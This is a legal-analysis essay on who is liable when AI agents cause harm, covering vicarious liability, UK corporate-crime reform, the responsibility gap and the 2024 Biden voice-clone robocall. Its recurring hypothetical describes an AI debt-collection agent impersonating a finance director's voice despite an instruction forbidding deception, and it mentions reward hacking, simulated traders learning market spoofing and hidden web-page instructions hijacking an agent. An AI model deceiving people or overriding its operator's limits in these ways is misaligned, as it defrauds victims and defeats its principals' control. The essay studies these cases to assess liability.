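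A company that supplies software can be a legal agent, however. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs at companies that used screening tools from Workday, a human-resources software company. None hired him, and one rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday for race, age and disability discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed part of the case, *Mobley v Workday*, to continue, because employers had delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday, which could therefore count as their agent. The judge wrote that an artificial line between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era".

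In that ruling the employers' agent is Workday, not its software, and the judge decided only that the claim could proceed. The claim also concerned disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others and the claimant need not prove intent to discriminate. Someone suing over a cloned voice would often have to prove a dishonest state of mind, and treating the vendor as an agent would not prove that.

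The judge's remark suggests, though, that a firm may have to compensate customers if its debt collector lies to them, but may owe nothing if it replaces him with an AI agent that tells the same lies. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, argued in 2024 that nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one. They would judge the conduct of AI agents by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done, which avoids asking what a program intended.

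The usual reasons for vicarious liability support applying it to operators of AI agents. The operator profits from the work, decides how much freedom to give the agent, and is better placed than a stranger to insure against its mistakes. But firms often replace people with equipment without becoming vicariously liable for it. A shop that replaces its night watchman with a burglar alarm is liable if it chose or maintained the alarm carelessly, but not every time the alarm fails. The right human comparison is also open to dispute. A firm that hires a genuinely independent debt-collection agency is not normally liable for the agency's wrongs, except for some statements made with the firm's apparent authority. An operator who rents an AI agent as a service could argue that he is in the same position.

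Ayres and Balkin's approach fits negligence well, because negligence already has an objective standard. In deceit, however, the defendant's dishonesty is part of the wrong. A court that removed that requirement would in effect create a new kind of liability for false statements, which seems a job for a legislature.

### Duties that nobody can hand over

A few defendants owe a non-delegable duty, which means they can give the work to someone else but remain responsible for how it is done. The leading case is *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), in which a ten-year-old girl suffered a severe brain injury during a school swimming lesson organised by an outside contractor. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her a non-delegable duty because she was in its care and had no say in how it arranged the lessons. Hospitals owe a similar duty to patients, and employers owe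 one to provide their staff with a safe system of work.

The Taskforce gives the example of an NHS trust, a public body that runs hospitals, that buys a diagnostic AI tool. If a defect in the tool harms a patient, the trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin (2026) point out in *New tech, old law* that the trust would probably ask the developer to share the cost. According to Mishcon de Reya, a party with such a duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the use of AI.

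The law is less clear when nobody was negligent. In *Woodland* the authority's liability depended on carelessness by the people who ran the lesson, and in the Taskforce's example somebody is at fault for the defect. If a well-tested tool goes wrong for reasons that no developer could have discovered, a trust could argue that it is not liable because there was no negligent performance. A patient would reply that she should be no worse protected when a hospital uses a machine than when it uses a contractor.

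This route could matter for impersonation where people depend on an institution. If a hospital's AI agent phoned a patient in her consultant's voice and told her to stop taking a medicine, she would have a strong claim against the hospital. A firm collecting a commercial debt has no such responsibility for its customers.

### How a company commits a crime

Companies cannot think either, so criminal courts had to decide whose thoughts count as theirs. American courts chose a wide rule. In *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad Co. v. United States* (1909), a railway and its assistant traffic manager had paid illegal rebates to favoured customers. The Supreme Court rejected the company's argument that it should not be criminally liable for what individual employees did, reasoning that a company can act only through such people. As Just Security summarises the rule, a company is guilty of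 a crime that an employee commits within the scope of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

English judges took a narrow view of whose acts count as a company's own. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a Tesco supermarket ran out of washing powder at a special price, but left the poster in the window and charged a customer the full price. The offence of misleading customers about prices did not require a guilty mind, but a business had a defence if it had taken reasonable precautions and the fault was that of "another person". The House of Lords held that the branch manager, who should have checked the shelves, was another person. Only those at the top, whom lawyers call the "directing mind and will", counted as the company itself.

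Large companies benefited most, because their important decisions may involve hundreds of people. Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026) calls the test almost impossible to satisfy for complex organisations, and notes that courts had held even chief executives might lack the necessary authority.

Parliament widened corporate criminal liability in two steps. The *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* made an organisation guilty if a senior manager, acting within the scope of their authority, committed one of a list of economic crimes. On 29 June 2026, section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act extended this rule to every offence. A senior manager is anyone, whatever their job title, who plays a significant role in running, or deciding how to run, all or a substantial part of the organisation's activities. The rule covers companies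 of all sizes, whether or not they gained anything, and a good compliance programme is no defence. By July 2026 prosecutors had not brought a case under the 2023 version.

The American and English rules both attribute a human being's crime to a company, so when only software was involved there may be no crime to attribute. Just Security predicts that companies will increasingly face criminal liability through AI, and suggests that the test would be whether the software acted within the scope of its "employment" and for the company's benefit. That test would determine when to attribute the software's conduct to the company, but a fraud prosecutor would still have to show that a person intended to defraud. Some American courts have let juries combine what several employees knew, but that doesn't help the prosecutor when none of them knew about the call.

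Under the English reform, a company could reduce its criminal exposure by giving a regional manager's work to an AI agent, because it would have one fewer senior manager whose crimes would count as its own. Prosecutors would have to look to whoever higher up chose the agent and decided how closely to monitor it.

### Failing to prevent fraud

Section 199 of the 2023 Act, in force since 1 September 2025, creates a separate offence that does not depend on who counts as the company. A large organisation is guilty if a person "associated" with it commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation or, in some cases, its clients. Prosecutors do not have to show that any director knew of the fraud. The organisation has a defence if it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud, or that it was reasonable to have none. An organisation is large if it meets at least two of three conditions: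 more than 250 employees, turnover above £36 million and assets above £18 million.

The associated person may be an employee, a legal agent, a subsidiary company or anyone else who performs services for the organisation or on its behalf. The Home Office's guidance, *Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023* (2024), says "agent" has its ordinary legal meaning, typically someone with authority to make contracts for the organisation. An AI agent is therefore not an associated person, and it cannot commit fraud or intend to benefit anyone. The prosecution must prove the underlying fraud to the criminal standard, even if nobody has been tried for it.

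People around the AI agent may qualify. An employee who sets it to deceive customers plainly does, even if he mainly wants a bonus, because the Home Office treats a salesman who lies to earn commission as also intending to benefit his employer. An outside company that runs an AI agent to phone the organisation's debtors on its behalf may qualify too. A company that merely sells the organisation software provides a service to it, which the guidance distinguishes from providing one on its behalf. In each case someone must still have been dishonest.

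Clifford Chance's *Failure to prevent fraud* (2026) found no publicised case in the offence's first year, which it describes as unsurprising because large fraud investigations take years. According to Equiniti's *Failure To Prevent Fraud* (2026), the barrister Jonathan Fisher estimated in a review for the government, published in July 2026, that only about 0.2 per cent of UK businesses are large enough for the offence to apply. Ministers can lower or remove the size thresholds without a new Act.

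Fisher proposed a further offence for online platforms that fail to take reasonable steps against fraud by their users. Simmons & Simmons' *The Fisher Fraud report* says it would have little in common with the existing offence except the name, because the fraudster would not have to be acting for the platform's benefit. The new offence could cover a social network that carries a fake video of a celebrity recommending an investment, but it might not cover a cloned voice on an ordinary phone line. The government has said it will carefully consider Fisher's 47 recommendations (LSE, *Dr Jonathan Fisher KC*, 2026).

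### Keeping something dangerous

The keeper of an animal can be liable for harm it causes even when no employee or guilty person was involved. In England, under the Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the injuries it causes however careful he was. The keeper of a dog is generally liable without negligence only if the dog had an unusual dangerous characteristic that he knew about. The Act does not apply to AI agents, but by analogy the operator of an ordinary agent with a clean record is like the keeper of an ordinary dog, while an operator who has already seen the agent impersonate somebody is like a keeper who knows his dog has bitten.

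Knowledge of that kind can also make a death a crime, as it did for Marjorie Knoller, whose dogs killed her neighbour in California. People had told her that the dogs had killed livestock and would be a liability in any household, and had advised her to muzzle and train them, but she kept walking them through the building without muzzles. The courts disagreed about how much she had to know. The trial judge thought murder required awareness of a high probability of death, while the Court of Appeal thought conscious disregard of a risk of serious injury was enough. The California Supreme Court required awareness of endangering life, a test between the two.

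The Ford Pinto trial concerned a manufacturer instead of a keeper. Ford had designed the car years before the 1978 crash, and Indiana's law on reckless homicide had only recently come to cover omissions, so the prosecution had to concentrate on what Ford failed to do in the weeks before the deaths. Ford had announced a recall that June, two months before the crash. Its lawyers argued that it was already acting as fast as it could, and the jury acquitted the company.

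A developer of AI models could be in Ford's position, with a product already in use and new evidence that it is dangerous. Unlike a carmaker, it can often change or withdraw its model within hours, which would make delay harder to excuse. According to Just Security, criminal charges would probably require facts like those in Knoller's case, such as repeated and credible warnings of specific, serious harm and a refusal to adopt feasible safeguards. It expects the standard of reasonable precautions to rise as people understand the risks better. But these are homicide cases, and a developer that ignored warnings about cloned voices would be reckless but not necessarily guilty of fraud.

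### Selling a service that criminals also use

When the criminal is a company's customer, courts ask for more than proof that the company knew about the crime. The FedEx prosecution collapsed after the judge asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had dealt with the company regularly but had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. Its competitor UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million. The evidence against Backpage was much stronger. The site rewrote prostitution advertisements and limited the number of reports it sent to a child-protection organisation. Two of its officers pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others.

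The US Supreme Court applied a similar principle to civil claims in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google, whose sites the group had used to recruit and raise money. The family lost because US law on aiding terrorism requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", and the companies had offered the group the same services they offered everyone else.

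Just Security compares these cases by how detailed the help was, whether it was mainly useful to criminals, and whether the business had shaped its services around them. A voice-cloning company that sells to audiobook publishers is close to FedEx, even if it knows that some customers are criminals. It would be closer to Backpage if it advised customers on getting a cloned voice past a bank's identity checks. In August 2025 a senior official at the US Justice Department said that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He was talking about digital assets, but he described the law as technology-neutral.

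These cases are about people who misuse a service. In versions B and C nobody asks the developer's model to deceive the clerk, so there may be no criminal customer for the developer to have helped.

### Negligence and the chain of causation

The Taskforce treats misuse by a person differently from autonomous action by an AI system. It compares a developer whose customer misuses AI with a knife maker, who knows that some buyers will stab people but is not generally liable when one does. The criminal's independent decision breaks the chain of causation. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) lists exceptions for AI that was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, and for misuse that the defendant could and should have prevented. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the facts would have to be for the developer to be liable.

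When an AI system acts autonomously, however, the Taskforce thinks it "highly likely" that the developer or the operator would be liable unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) reports that the Taskforce draws an analogy with children. Courts do not usually let a child's act break the chain of causation, even if the act was deliberate, and an AI system with limited autonomy may be similar. The developer can therefore be more exposed to liability when a user asks only for a result than when the user orders an impersonation, because there may be no human decision to impersonate between the developer and the victim.

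A claimant in negligence must prove a duty and a breach of it, as well as causation. The Taskforce expects careless users and makers of narrow applications to be liable more often than developers of general-purpose models, whose customers put them to uses that the developers could not have foreseen. In English law, a defendant usually owes a stranger no duty to avoid causing purely financial loss unless he took on some responsibility to that person. Someone injured after a cloned voice frightens them into running into the road therefore has a far more promising claim than a fraud victim whom it tricks into making a payment.

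The Taskforce also identifies several ways to prove a claim when nobody can reconstruct how the model worked. Experts can experiment on the same system. Where a defendant should have kept records and did not, the court may judge the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. A court may also relax the usual "but for" test of causation. Bishop and Richards-Gaskin give the example of two waste plants, one with human staff and one run by AI, that negligently release equal amounts of waste into a river. The pollution exceeds a harmful level only because of the combined waste, and each plant may be liable because it materially contributed to the damage.

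### The debt-collection example again

In version A, the owner's order makes him personally guilty of fraud. If his firm is a company, section 250 probably makes it guilty too, because he runs it. The firm's size does not matter for that offence. The developer can rely on *Taamneh* and the knife if its model had reasonable safeguards.

In version B, the logs are equivalent to the warnings Knoller received. If a jury infers from the logs that the owner meant the AI agent to keep lying, he and his company are both guilty of fraud. In a larger business, the person who read the logs might be a collections manager too junior to count as a senior manager. If he committed fraud, the business could still be guilty of failing to prevent it, and it would struggle to show that its procedures were reasonable if it let an AI agent make calls that nobody reviewed. If the manager was only careless, he committed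 no fraud, so the business is not guilty of failing to prevent one.

In version C, an American court would probably hold the owner's firm liable if a human employee had made the call, because collecting the debt was his job and he did it for the firm. An English court might not, because of *Armagas*. With an AI agent, there is nobody for the firm to be vicariously liable for in either country. The customer would have to rely on negligence, arguing that one line forbidding deception was a poor precaution when the owner could have switched off the voice-cloning tool or insisted on approving calls. Even if a court agreed, the customer's loss is purely financial, and it may be small, because the 40,000 pounds paid a debt the customer owed.

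## The argument that nobody is responsible, 2004 to 2025

In version C of the debt-collection example, a clerk paid 40,000 pounds to a caller who faked her finance director's voice. The owner is probably innocent of fraud, the developer did nothing criminal by training a model, and no court can convict the AI agent. Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) described similar cases involving lifts, a Mars vehicle and a robot dog. It gave the problem its name, and lawyers and philosophers have been responding to its argument ever since.

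### From control to the gap

When people hold someone responsible, they expect her to be able to explain what she intended and believed, or they think she deserves a reaction such as resentment or praise. Matthias argues that either attitude is fair only if she had control, meaning that she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.

The manufacturer of an ordinary machine hands control to the operator through the instruction manual, which sets out how the machine will behave. Even a candle has implied instructions. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he alone is to blame. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame, because nobody who lights a candle expects that.

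Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Matthias imagines a vehicle on Mars that films the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was, and uses this information to choose its route. One day it drives into a hole. The operator did not send it there, and the programmer can say that the program was sound and that the vehicle was relying on experience it had gathered since landing. In another example, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and loses money. In a third, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a child. Matthias thinks that nobody had enough control over these machines to deserve the blame.

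Matthias traces programmers' loss of control through the history of programming. Someone who writes a program line by line can find and correct every error. If she builds a system out of explicit rules, she may not know the order in which it will apply them, but she can still read them. A neural network stores what it has learned as numbers, so she can only test it and watch what it does. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, makes mistakes part of the method. A program that roams the internet may go wrong long before its maker hears about it. Human supervision does not always solve the problem, because the machine may be too fast for the supervisor or have information that she lacks. Since Matthias does not expect society to give up such machines, he concludes that it must change its moral practice and its legislation, or else blame people unjustly.

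The argument assumes that responsibility always requires control, which is open to challenge. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, including liability to pay compensation. But a bus company must pay for harm caused by a driver who ignored its orders, and a tiger's keeper must pay for harm the tiger causes, however careful he was. The argument is much more convincing for crimes that require a guilty mind.

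The other doubtful step is the claim that the control must extend to the particular thing the machine did. In a footnote Matthias considers a manufacturer who knows that 97 per cent of its lifts run very close to their best performance. He says this knowledge is no use for assigning responsibility, since it does not rule out an error in any one lift. But recklessness and negligence are largely about knowledge of that sort. A builder who throws bricks off a roof can be reckless without knowing which brick will hit someone. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, and many of the replies to him similarly shift attention from what the machine did to what a human decided earlier.

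### Hallevy's three models

Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli professor of criminal law, tried to show that existing criminal law leaves no gap in responsibility. *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) proposed three models for finding someone to convict. One of his examples is a Japanese motorcycle-factory worker who died in 1981 when a robot arm pushed him into a neighbouring machine. As Hallevy tells it, the robot had identified the man as a threat to its mission and calculated that this was the most efficient way to remove him. That is hard to believe, because factory robots of that period mostly repeated fixed movements, but it shows the kind of case he had in mind.

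Hallevy's "perpetration-via-another" model applies the doctrine of innocent agency to machines. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam (2022), in *A Critique of Gabriel Hallevy's Models of Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities*, describe his two examples. In one, a programmer writes software that makes a factory robot burn down the factory when it is empty at night. In the other, a householder orders a servant robot to attack intruders. The robot has no more legal significance than a burglar's screwdriver, and the programmer or householder is the perpetrator. The model only works if a human wanted the crime. Hallevy accepts that it does not suit software that nobody designed to commit the offence, or an AI system that commits one based on its own accumulated experience.

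For those cases he turns to the "natural-probable-consequence" model. It borrows a rule from the law on accomplices, under which a person answers for an offence that was a natural and probable consequence of his own conduct. In Hallevy's example, a pilot flying into a storm tries to turn back, and the autopilot, programmed to protect the mission, treats him as a threat and kills him by ejecting him or cutting off his air, though nobody planned his death. A programmer with no criminal purpose is liable if a reasonable person would have foreseen the offence, even if he did not. But if a programmer sends an AI system to rob a bank and it kills someone who resists, he is guilty of the killing as though he had intended it.

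In this model, the innocent programmer is liable for negligence, which is enough for some kinds of homicide but not for fraud. Kingston makes the same point about any offence that requires knowledge. The bank robber's liability depends on a rule that varies between countries and that *Jogee* narrowed in England.

Hallevy's "direct liability" model is the most controversial because it treats the AI system itself as the offender. A spider that bites or a parrot that repeats a slander cannot form a guilty mind. Hallevy thinks some AI systems are different because they take in information about the world, analyse it and can distinguish what is permitted from what is forbidden. A human who meets both the physical and the mental requirements of an offence is guilty, and he sees no reason to exempt a machine that meets them too. The model is easiest to apply to offences with no mental requirement,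 such as Kingston's example of a self-driving car that breaks the speed limit. Any guilt of the machine would be in addition to that of its programmer or user.

In the preface to *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hallevy (2015) grants that perhaps no machine should be criminally liable, at least yet. But he calls machine liability an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless legislators change the basic definitions of criminal law. This overstates the case, because criminal offences apply to persons and an AI system is not a legal person, however well its behaviour matches the rest of an offence's definition.

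All three models also imply a single programmer whom a prosecutor could name. Ogunnoiki and Oraegbunam describe a hypothetical self-driving car that kills a woman. Its software comes from a company with 2,000 programmers around the world, and its hardware comes from a cheap manufacturer with a record of safety violations. Tracing the fault to one programmer would be a huge task, and the manufacturer would escape liability under every model. If the code is open source, strangers may also have changed it.

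The Law Commission points out that long supply chains are nothing new. In *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the foundation of modern negligence law, the House of Lords held that the maker of a bottle of ginger beer could be liable for a snail inside it, although the customer had no dealings with the maker. That solves the problem for civil claims, where a company can be made to pay without anyone identifying who was at fault, but it is less help to a prosecutor who has to prove a guilty mind.

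### The bot that bought ecstasy

For a while, it seemed that a real case might test these ideas. In November 2014 an artists' group called !Mediengruppe Bitnik sent an online shopping bot, the Random Darknet Shopper, to a darknet marketplace. It had 100 dollars a week to spend in Bitcoin and chose its purchases at random. Lagioia and Sartor (2019), in *AI Systems Under Criminal Law*, list what it bought, including fake designer jeans, a baseball cap with a hidden camera, a set of fire-brigade master keys and ten ecstasy pills. The artists displayed everything at an exhibition in Zurich. When the show closed, the public prosecutor in St Gallen confiscated the pills and the bot and threatened to prosecute.

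Three months later the prosecutor dropped the case and gave the bot back, because the public interest in the questions the artwork raised justified possessing and showing the drugs. Since that decision depended on the project being art, it did not settle who is guilty when software buys drugs that nobody ordered.

Lagioia and Sartor therefore change the facts to see what would happen without the artistic defence. If the artists had built the bot to buy drugs, they would be guilty, and the bot would be their instrument or innocent agent. If they had wanted drugs and the bot had bought weapons as well, their liability for the weapons would depend on how far the law holds people responsible for the probable consequences of a criminal plan. If they had wanted nothing illegal but had taken an unreasonable risk, they would be guilty of any offence for which recklessness or negligence is enough.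 This last case seems closest to what the artists did, because a bot buying at random in that market was highly likely to buy something illegal.

The gap appears only in the last variation, which corresponds to version C. There, the bot commits the offence, but its makers and users neither intended that nor took an unreasonable risk. This covers far fewer cases than Matthias described, since his examples include machines that their makers knew would sometimes go wrong.

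Lagioia and Sartor think that some software has internal states close enough to human mental states to count as mens rea. Such software represents beliefs about the world, goals, and plans for reaching them. For example, a program told to find a music track at the lowest price within fifteen minutes ends its search with a belief about which seller is cheapest and an intention to buy there. Lagioia and Sartor accept, however, that the program would not be guilty unless a legislature made it a person under criminal law.

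### Whether to punish the machine

Even if nobody is guilty of a crime, victims may still be able to sue, but Lagioia and Sartor give several reasons why compensation may not deter enough. Some crimes, such as buying drugs, have no obvious victim to compensate. Many go undetected, so an owner could make more from an AI system's frauds than he has to repay. Civil courts generally award damages for harm that happened, whereas criminal law also punishes attempts. Their example is a medical robot that tries to kill an expensive patient to save an insurer money and fails because a nurse notices the lethal drug.

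Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, make a careful case for punishing AI systems and then reject it. The law already punishes companies, which have no minds of their own, and some human offences need no mens rea. Punishing an AI system might deter others and express society's condemnation, and it need not be out of proportion to the system's culpability. But it could be costly and would require radical changes to the law. Abbott and Sarch prefer modest changes to the offences that apply to people, perhaps with wider civil liability. Lagioia and Sartor also do not recommend punishment, which they call "unneeded, outlandish, and merely speculative" in present conditions.

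Sartor returned to the subject with Elina Nerantzi in *"Hard AI Crime": The Deterrence Turn* (Nerantzi and Sartor, 2024). They use "hard AI crimes" for cases in which an AI system does something that would be a crime for a human, but no human or machine can fairly be blamed. Their example is a trading system that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent this. They propose to stop looking for someone or something to blame and concentrate on deterrence, in a scheme separate from criminal law. An AI system that weighs gains against losses would treat a penalty as a loss, whether or not it deserved one.

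The trading example has some experimental support. *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated market in which software traders learned by trial and error to profit from placing false orders that misled other traders.

Deterrence could plausibly work on a trading system of that kind, because it adjusts its behaviour to a running total of profit. Lagioia and Sartor suggested a simple method in 2019, in which the state would fine the user and the user would deduct the fine from the sum of money that the system was trying to increase. An AI agent that runs on a language model and follows written instructions usually has no such sum. A fine would mainly affect the owner, who could then decide whether to supervise the agent more closely, much like an ordinary penalty for owners.

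Lagioia and Sartor also propose widening recklessness to cover people who know that their conduct is risky but don't know the specific danger. Someone who knew that an AI system might make unlawful purchases would be guilty if the system bought ecstasy, even if he had never thought of drugs. They accept that this may require new legislation, because nobody should be guilty of something that was not a crime when he did it.

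Others are wary of stretching criminal law in this way. Panattoni (2025), in *Generative AI and criminal law*, separates "malicious" interactions with AI, where a human means to commit a crime, from "dangerous" ones, where people use a lawful system lawfully but it still causes serious harm. The malicious cases raise few new problems about responsibility. In the dangerous ones, she warns, fear of a new technology may tempt governments to use punishment to manage risk. King and colleagues report a related worry about serious offences. If a legislature lowers the mental requirement and reduces the penalty to match, the sentence can seem too light for what the victim suffered and too heavy for what the defendant did.

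### The company whose AI system lies to investors

The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose AI system sends investors false letters that no employee reads. This example is closer to impersonation because the wrong consists of false statements.

The analysis assumes, in the prosecution's favour, that the company "made" the statements its system sent. The offence, under section 89 of the Financial Services Act, also requires an intention to induce investors to enter an agreement, or recklessness about whether the statement may do so. That should be easy to prove, since the company set up the letters to win investment. It is harder to prove that anyone at the company had the necessary state of mind about the lies.

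The knowledge requirement is not met because no human read the letters. An American proposal might lead to a different answer. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) argue that the law can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular purposes without making the system a person or supposing that it is conscious. Their approach could allow a court to call the lies deliberate, but the court would still need a reason to attribute that intent to the company. The company's profit from the lies might be reason enough in a civil claim, but a criminal conviction would rest on a state of mind that no human had.

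Recklessness is more promising for the prosecution than the Law Commission suggests, because it is about risk. A director who realises that some of the letters may well contain lies seems reckless even if she could not say which, though not knowing what any particular letter contained is a good answer to a charge of knowledge.

The directors have a better answer if they never thought of the risk or reasonably believed it was tiny. That depends on how the company developed, tested and used the system. If they tested it for months and checked a sample of its letters, they would have a good defence. Their defence would be weaker if they trained it to maximise investment and checked nothing. Earlier in the same paper, the Law Commission describes "reward hacking", where a system reaches its target by a route its developers did not want, as a known concern about current AI. A director who had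 read about it would find it hard to say that the danger had not occurred to her.

The prosecution must also show that someone senior enough in the company was aware of the risk. Section 250 of the Crime and Policing Act would not help if the only person aware was a junior employee who had seen complaints from investors and told nobody.

### When the unexpected is foreseeable

Unpredictability is a weak defence in negligence because even a very small risk can be foreseeable, as the Law Commission's cleaning robot example shows. If a machine is known to be unpredictable, that is a reason to take more care with it. Matthias, by contrast, thought that makers who cannot predict a machine's behaviour cannot be responsible for it.

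The Law Commission acknowledges that this reply creates a difficulty. If unexpected behaviour is always to be expected, then perhaps every harm that an autonomous system causes is foreseeable, and foreseeability no longer separates the makers who should pay from those who should not. The court would have to draw that distinction solely by asking whether they took reasonable care.

The rest of causation can also be hard to prove when nobody knows why a system acted as it did. The claimant can easily show that the baby would not have been hurt if nobody had sold the family a robot, but she must also connect the injury to a breach of duty. If the makers breached their duty by leaving crawling infants out of their tests, she must show that better tests would probably have prevented this accident, and the makers may reply that the robot's behaviour had nothing to do with crawling.

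The reply to Matthias is weaker in criminal law, because recklessness depends on the defendant's own awareness, and a defendant may not have foreseen a harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen.

Another answer, from the Law Commission, is that some gaps should stay open. Some harms caused by humans alone also lead to no liability, so a harm without a liable person is neither peculiar to AI nor necessarily a mistake. The useful question is whether the gap defeats the purposes of civil or criminal liability. Matthias gave the example of a technician who steers a vehicle across Mars by remote control, in a sandstorm, with signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. The vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame, and the public bears the cost. He did not think this called for any reform.

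The Mars vehicle is a poor guide to impersonation, though, because losing it would have been an accident even with a human driver. A human who made a false call in a finance director's voice would be committing a wrong. The argument for closing a responsibility gap is stronger when an AI system does something the law forbids people to do intentionally.

### Can an AI agent's choice break the chain?

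Owners might argue in their defence that the AI agent acted independently, so its choice to impersonate someone was an intervening act. Under Hart and Honoré's formula, that choice does not break the chain of causation, because the AI agent is not a person, even if the choice looks deliberate and rests on better information than the owner had.

A false call that the AI agent makes to get an invoice paid is not an extraordinary event like the hospital fire, because it is closely connected with the instruction to get invoices paid. It would be different if the agent malfunctioned and began ringing strangers with bomb threats, or if an outsider took control of it by hiding instructions in a web page that it read. In the second case a human being would have made a free choice, and the owner could rely on the outsider's act in the usual way, unless he should have guarded against it.

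Treating AI agents as responsible beings could help the people who deploy them avoid liability. Lagioia and Sartor compare a sophisticated AI system to a partial psychopath, a person who understands rules and penalties but feels no moral reason to obey. Courts generally hold such people responsible, so Lagioia and Sartor think an AI system could be responsible without having moral feelings. But if a court agreed, the AI agent's decision would start to resemble that of the man who injected himself with heroin in *Kennedy*, and the person who set the agent running could argue that he had not caused what followed. Hallevy expects a machine's guilt to add to the guilt of the humans around it. It might instead give an owner who intended no crime a defence, leaving only a program to blame, which has no money or liberty to lose.

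### Versions B and C

Version B, where the owner had read about an earlier impersonation in the logs, is outside the responsibility gap even by Matthias's criteria, because the owner knew the relevant facts and could have switched the AI agent off. Hallevy's second model would also cover him, but it understates his fault, because he knew of the risk and the model requires only that a reasonable person would have noticed it.

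Version C, where the owner forbade deception and had no warning, falls in the responsibility gap for fraud. Hallevy's first model fails because the owner wanted no crime, his second because fraud cannot be committed by negligence, and his third because the AI agent is not a person. If the owner had instead hired a human debt collector and told him not to deceive anyone, and the collector had faked the finance director's voice, the collector would be guilty of fraud and the owner would still be innocent. Using an AI agent therefore removes the only person a court could have convicted of fraud.

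Whether that matters depends on the purpose of a conviction. If the purpose is to blame someone who deserves it, nobody in version C does, and convicting the owner would be the injustice that Matthias wanted to avoid. If the purpose is deterrence, it does matter, because the human collector had a reason to fear prison and the AI agent does not. That is a reason to make owners take precautions, but it does not justify calling a careless owner a fraudster.

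Lagioia and Sartor's wider definition of recklessness might cover the owner in version C for offences other than fraud. His instruction to the AI agent not to deceive anyone could be evidence against him, because it shows that he had thought about the possibility. An owner who had never thought about it might then be safer. An English court could avoid that result by asking whether running the AI agent was a reasonable risk, and by counting the instruction as one precaution among others.

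The line between the versions also gives owners a reason not to read the logs, since the owner in version B is worse off for having read them. King and colleagues quote the legal scholar Williams, who warned that complex systems give people "a great incentive" to avoid finding out what the systems are doing. Wilful blindness, where American courts recognise it, covers an owner who suspects deception and deliberately leaves the logs unopened, but not one who suspects nothing and never checks.

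An owner who ordered the impersonation, as in version A, may also tell a jury that his case is version C. Defendants have made similar claims about computer viruses. Kingston describes a British teenager accused of overloading a computer system, whose lawyer argued that a malicious program had launched the attack from his computer and deleted itself before the police examined the machine. The jury accepted that this might be true. With an AI agent, the written instructions would usually show who asked for the false voice, if somebody had kept them.

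## Impersonation offences and the first voice-clone cases, 2019 to 2026

In New Hampshire's 2024 robocall case, the man who ordered the fake voice admitted it, and his instructions survived in emails and texts. A jury acquitted him on every count, but a federal regulator fined him $6 million and a federal judge ordered him to pay damages over the same calls.

### A call in Joe Biden's voice

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of New Hampshire voters received an automated call in what seemed to be President Biden's voice. It used one of his favourite words, "malarkey", and urged them to save their vote for the November election, although voting in a primary has no effect on anyone's right to vote in November. Confused voters rang Kathy Sullivan all evening because the caller ID showed her mobile number. She was a former chair of the state's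 Democratic Party and was helping to run a campaign to write Biden's name on the ballot.

Steve Kramer, a political consultant, organised the calls. He had been working for Dean Phillips, who was challenging Biden for the nomination, but Kramer and the Phillips campaign both said the campaign knew nothing about them. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, reconstructs his preparations.

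Kramer wrote the script himself and emailed it at 8:57 on the Saturday morning to Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans street magician who knew how to use AI tools. By 10:13 Carpenter had sent back two recordings made with software from the voice company ElevenLabs, and Kramer's father paid him $150. Kramer then sent the recording to Voice Broadcasting, a company that places automated calls, along with a list of likely Democratic voters, the hours for calling and the number to display. That number was Sullivan's, which he had found in public election-finance records. He wanted a local number because people are more likely to answer one. Voice Broadcasting placed 9,581 calls using the equipment of a related firm, Life Corporation. Lingo Telecom put many of them onto the phone network.

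### Whether the magician was an innocent agent

Carpenter knew the voice was fake, but he says he did not know that Biden hadn't agreed to it. In the Associated Press's *Magician says political consultant hired him to create AI robocall* (2024), he said he thought Kramer worked for the Biden campaign and that the recording would save the candidate a trip to a studio. If so, he was like someone who takes something from a house after being falsely told that the owner agreed.

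Some evidence supports Carpenter's account. Kramer said on a podcast that the person who made the recording "had no knowledge of how I was going to use it", and he had little to gain by saying so. When the news broke, Kramer texted Carpenter a link to an article with the message "Shhhhhhh", and Carpenter replied in disbelief. According to Carpenter, Kramer then told him to delete their emails.

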